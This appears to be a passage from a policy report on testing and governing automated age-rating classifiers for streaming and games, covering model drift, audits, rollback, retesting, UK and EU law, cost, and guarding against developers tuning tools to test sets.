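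Detection models for text also tend to become less accurate over time, because people invent new slang. BolNews' *Australia* describes a report in which the country's online safety regulator criticised the games companies Valve and Roblox for not regularly retraining their language-detection models. Retraining helps only if the new examples include what has changed, and the retrained model also needs testing.

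Complaints are a poor substitute for audits. The department received only two complaints about the Netflix tool's decisions during the pilot, but if the tool under-rated titles at the rate found in the evaluation, about 97 of its 2,473 ratings were too low. Most viewers don't know the Board's standard, and some couldn't see the rating because Netflix didn't display it on every device. A complaint can still be a useful lead. If a parent reports a stabbing in one episode, officers should check the other episodes and similar titles.

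The service also needs a rollback plan for withdrawing a faulty tool. It should keep the previous version ready to use and record which version rated each title. The Amazon tool made about 14 decisions a day in its first nine months. If a service working at that speed discovered after 30 days that its latest version was faulty, it would have to recheck about 410 titles. Without a record of versions, it might have to recheck everything.

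A tool that mislabels one title can repeat the mistake in the next, so revoking individual ratings isn't enough. After a revocation, the Board notifies the tool's owner, and the department works with the owner to correct the logic. For more serious problems, the minister can withdraw approval. A service could add a step between correction and withdrawal, such as returning all anime to human raters if an audit finds that the tool no longer meets the limit for anime.

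### When to test again

The service should retest each new version of the model, even after a small change, because an update to an underlying network can break the classifier built on it. The retest should cover every cell, because extra training on anime could reduce accuracy on live action.

A change in the rules also requires a test. In September 2024, Australia raised the minimum rating for games with paid loot boxes (purchases with random contents) to M, and for games with simulated gambling to R 18+. The number of R 18+ ratings from the IARC tool rose from 1,944 to 7,501 that year, while its total decisions rose by only 2%. The increase suggests the tool applied the new rule quickly, as expected of a questionnaire with fixed rules, but doesn't show whether developers described their games correctly.

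Australia is rewriting its guidelines for films, games and publications in their first full update since 1995, and the Classification Board (2026) was still commenting on the proposals in its submission. The proposals in the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise the classification guidelines* (2025) include using the same criteria across different media and adopting a "single-touch" principle, which would reduce the need to reclassify different versions of the same work. This principle would save time, but a mistaken rating could then carry over to more versions.

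The catalogue can change even when the tool and the rules stay the same. If a service that mostly shows live-action drama buys a library of anime, it should test the tool on the new titles before release, or have people rate those titles.

### What UK and EU law requires

The law in the UK and the EU treats streaming services differently from platforms that host users' posts.

The UK's Communications Act 2003 requires providers of on-demand services to ensure that under-18s don't normally see or hear material that might seriously impair their development. The Media Act 2024 requires Ofcom to review the services' audience protection measures, including age ratings, and provides for a code of standards for the largest services. Neither act sets an accuracy test for a tool that produces age ratings.

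Platforms that host users' posts come under the Online Safety Act 2023. Under Ofcom's codes of practice for the act, some of them should match uploads against known images of child sexual abuse. This matching can't find new material, and neither could Facebook's search for copies of the Christchurch video. Many larger or riskier platforms should also set targets for the accuracy and speed of their moderation, but they choose the targets themselves.

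The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers streaming, requires member states to ensure that children don't normally see or hear programmes that may impair their development, and that viewers get enough information about such content. The strictest measures apply to the most harmful material, such as gratuitous violence and pornography. The directive doesn't set common age categories or a maximum error rate, so each country can keep its own rating system.

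The EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms, comes closer to requiring test results. Most platforms that use automated moderation must publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest must break these down by official EU language, which could reveal that a classifier works well in English but poorly in Estonian. The act doesn't require a breakdown by medium or drawing style, and it sets no minimum recall.

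### Cost, delay and tuning to the test

Strict gates require a lot of viewing time. Testing 59 titles in each of 60 cells would mean watching 3,540 titles. At an hour and three-quarters each, that would take one person about 826 working days, or a body the size of Australia's Board most of a year. Testing five broad cells would take one person about 69 working days. A service could start with broad cells and divide them where it finds errors, though it might miss a weakness in a small group.

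Testers could save time by using titles that people have already rated. But if the developers trained the classifier on those titles, the test would overstate its accuracy, so the testers need to know exactly what was in the training set.

Delaying the release of a tool can also leave content unrated. According to the Classification Board, the reforms that introduced accredited classifiers, together with the new Amazon tool, led to ratings for a large amount of content previously outside the Australian system. An imperfect rating may be better for parents than none, provided they know how reliable it is. But a quick launch doesn't always require an automated tool. When HBO Max opened in Australia, its owner used accredited classifiers to rate 1,603 titles, and reused many ratings from broadcasters.

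Repeated testing can also let a poor tool pass. Suppose a tool under-rates 8% of titles and must under-rate none of 60 test titles to pass. Its chance of passing is 0.7%. If the developers submit 20 versions with the same error rate, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 13%. Real versions make many of the same mistakes, so the chance of one passing by luck alone is usually smaller. But developers who see which titles failed can adjust the tool to those titles, which raises its score without necessarily making it better on others.

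Testers can prevent much of this by limiting the number of attempts, keeping the final test titles secret and using new ones each time, as the department did in the Netflix pilot. New titles are easy to find for live-action drama but scarce for stop-motion, so if a tool fails on stop-motion, a fair second test may not be possible for many months.
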